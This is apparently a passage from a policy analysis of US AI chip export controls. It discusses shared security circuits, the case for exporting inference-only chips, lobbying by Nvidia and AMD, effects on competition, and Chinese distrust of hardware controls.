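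Designers could avoid most of this cost by sharing the security circuits. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have already developed a common open design, called Caliptra, for the part of a chip that stores keys and checks software. Broadcom, which helps to design more than half of all custom chips, could put the same security block into many of them. A regulator would still need to check how each chip connects to the block, because the block is no use if data can bypass it. A flaw in a shared block would also affect every chip that used it.

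The number of designs hardly matters for measures that work outside the chip. An inspector can count racks of TPUs and GPUs in the same visit, and a cloud company's identity checks are the same whatever hardware the customer rents.

### Could an inference-only chip be sold more freely?

If a chip could run models but not train them, a government might allow more exports of it. Foreign hospitals and businesses would get their AI services while training stayed restricted. Huizenga's text leaves some room for this, as it calls for the department to consider looser country restrictions for chips with security mechanisms.

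One objection is that reinforcement learning has made inference part of training. If a developer uses 60% of its GPU time for generation and moves that work to freely sold inference chips, its restricted GPUs can do 2.5 times as much of the remaining work. A seller couldn't tell from the hardware whether the chips were being used for this or for an ordinary chat service.

American policy also treats inference as a potential danger. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the November rule, it referred to computing power for "training or running" advanced models and listed cyber-espionage and weapons development among the dangerous uses. Someone who already has a capable model needs only inference to use it for either purpose.

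Chips with one model built in are a better candidate. They can't accept new parameters, so they can't generate answers for training successive versions of a new model, and a regulator could test the built-in model once before approving exports. Taalas's HC1, with its small model from 2024, would be an easy case. A chip containing a frontier model would not, since its owner could use the model without the developer being able to monitor it, and nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. Chips with weaker models are therefore safer to sell freely but less useful to buyers.

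### Objections to relying on a few firms

Governing through a handful of companies makes the government dependent on them. Nvidia understands its chips far better than any official, and it has a large financial interest in the rules. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of profit overriding national security. The contrast between Nvidia's private comments to Foster and its trade association's public position is a concrete example of this worry.

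Defenders can reply that the lobbying had not worked by early December, when all three measures were still in the bill. The spread of custom chips would also give officials more than one source of technical advice, although they would have more companies to supervise. If Nvidia claimed that location checks were impossible, Google or a start-up could prove otherwise. Expertise inside government also matters. Stan reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the November rule, which surprised a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations.

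Small and foreign firms complain instead that the rules protect the companies already in the lead. Fixed costs burden small designers most. American cloud companies can also receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if the exporter files reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. A government that finds it convenient to have three suppliers may become reluctant to see a fourth, whereas competition authorities want new entrants. Regulators could partly address these problems by exempting small volumes, paying for shared security circuits or accepting inspections in place of new hardware, and Huizenga's text lets requirements vary by region and company. But some harm to competition is built into the rules, because they deliberately favour American operators, which are easier for Washington to supervise.

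Distrust between states is harder to remedy. Beijing denounced the chip measures when they entered the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied building any. Buyers who already suspect hidden controls in their chips are unlikely to welcome official ones. Designers can reduce this fear by publishing the security circuits and limiting them to reporting a chip's location. Two governments that had agreed on limits could also each hold one of two keys needed to change a chip's settings. No such agreement exists, so for now China would have to trust a mechanism that its main rival controls. American allies also have reasons for doubt, because the November rule threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

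The controls could still drive Chinese buyers to Huawei's chips, a risk familiar from the H20 dispute. Huizenga's text allows for this with an annual review of foreign competitors and a waiver if they become strong enough. Supporters of the controls answer that China won't be able to make enough substitutes for some years.

The reply is more convincing for sales than for rentals, because a sold chip adds permanently to the buyer's capacity, while a renter depends on a company that can cut off access. A strict ban on renting gives up that influence. The November rule keeps some of it by having officials decide licences case by case, and the rule's effect on substitution will depend on how many licences they grant.
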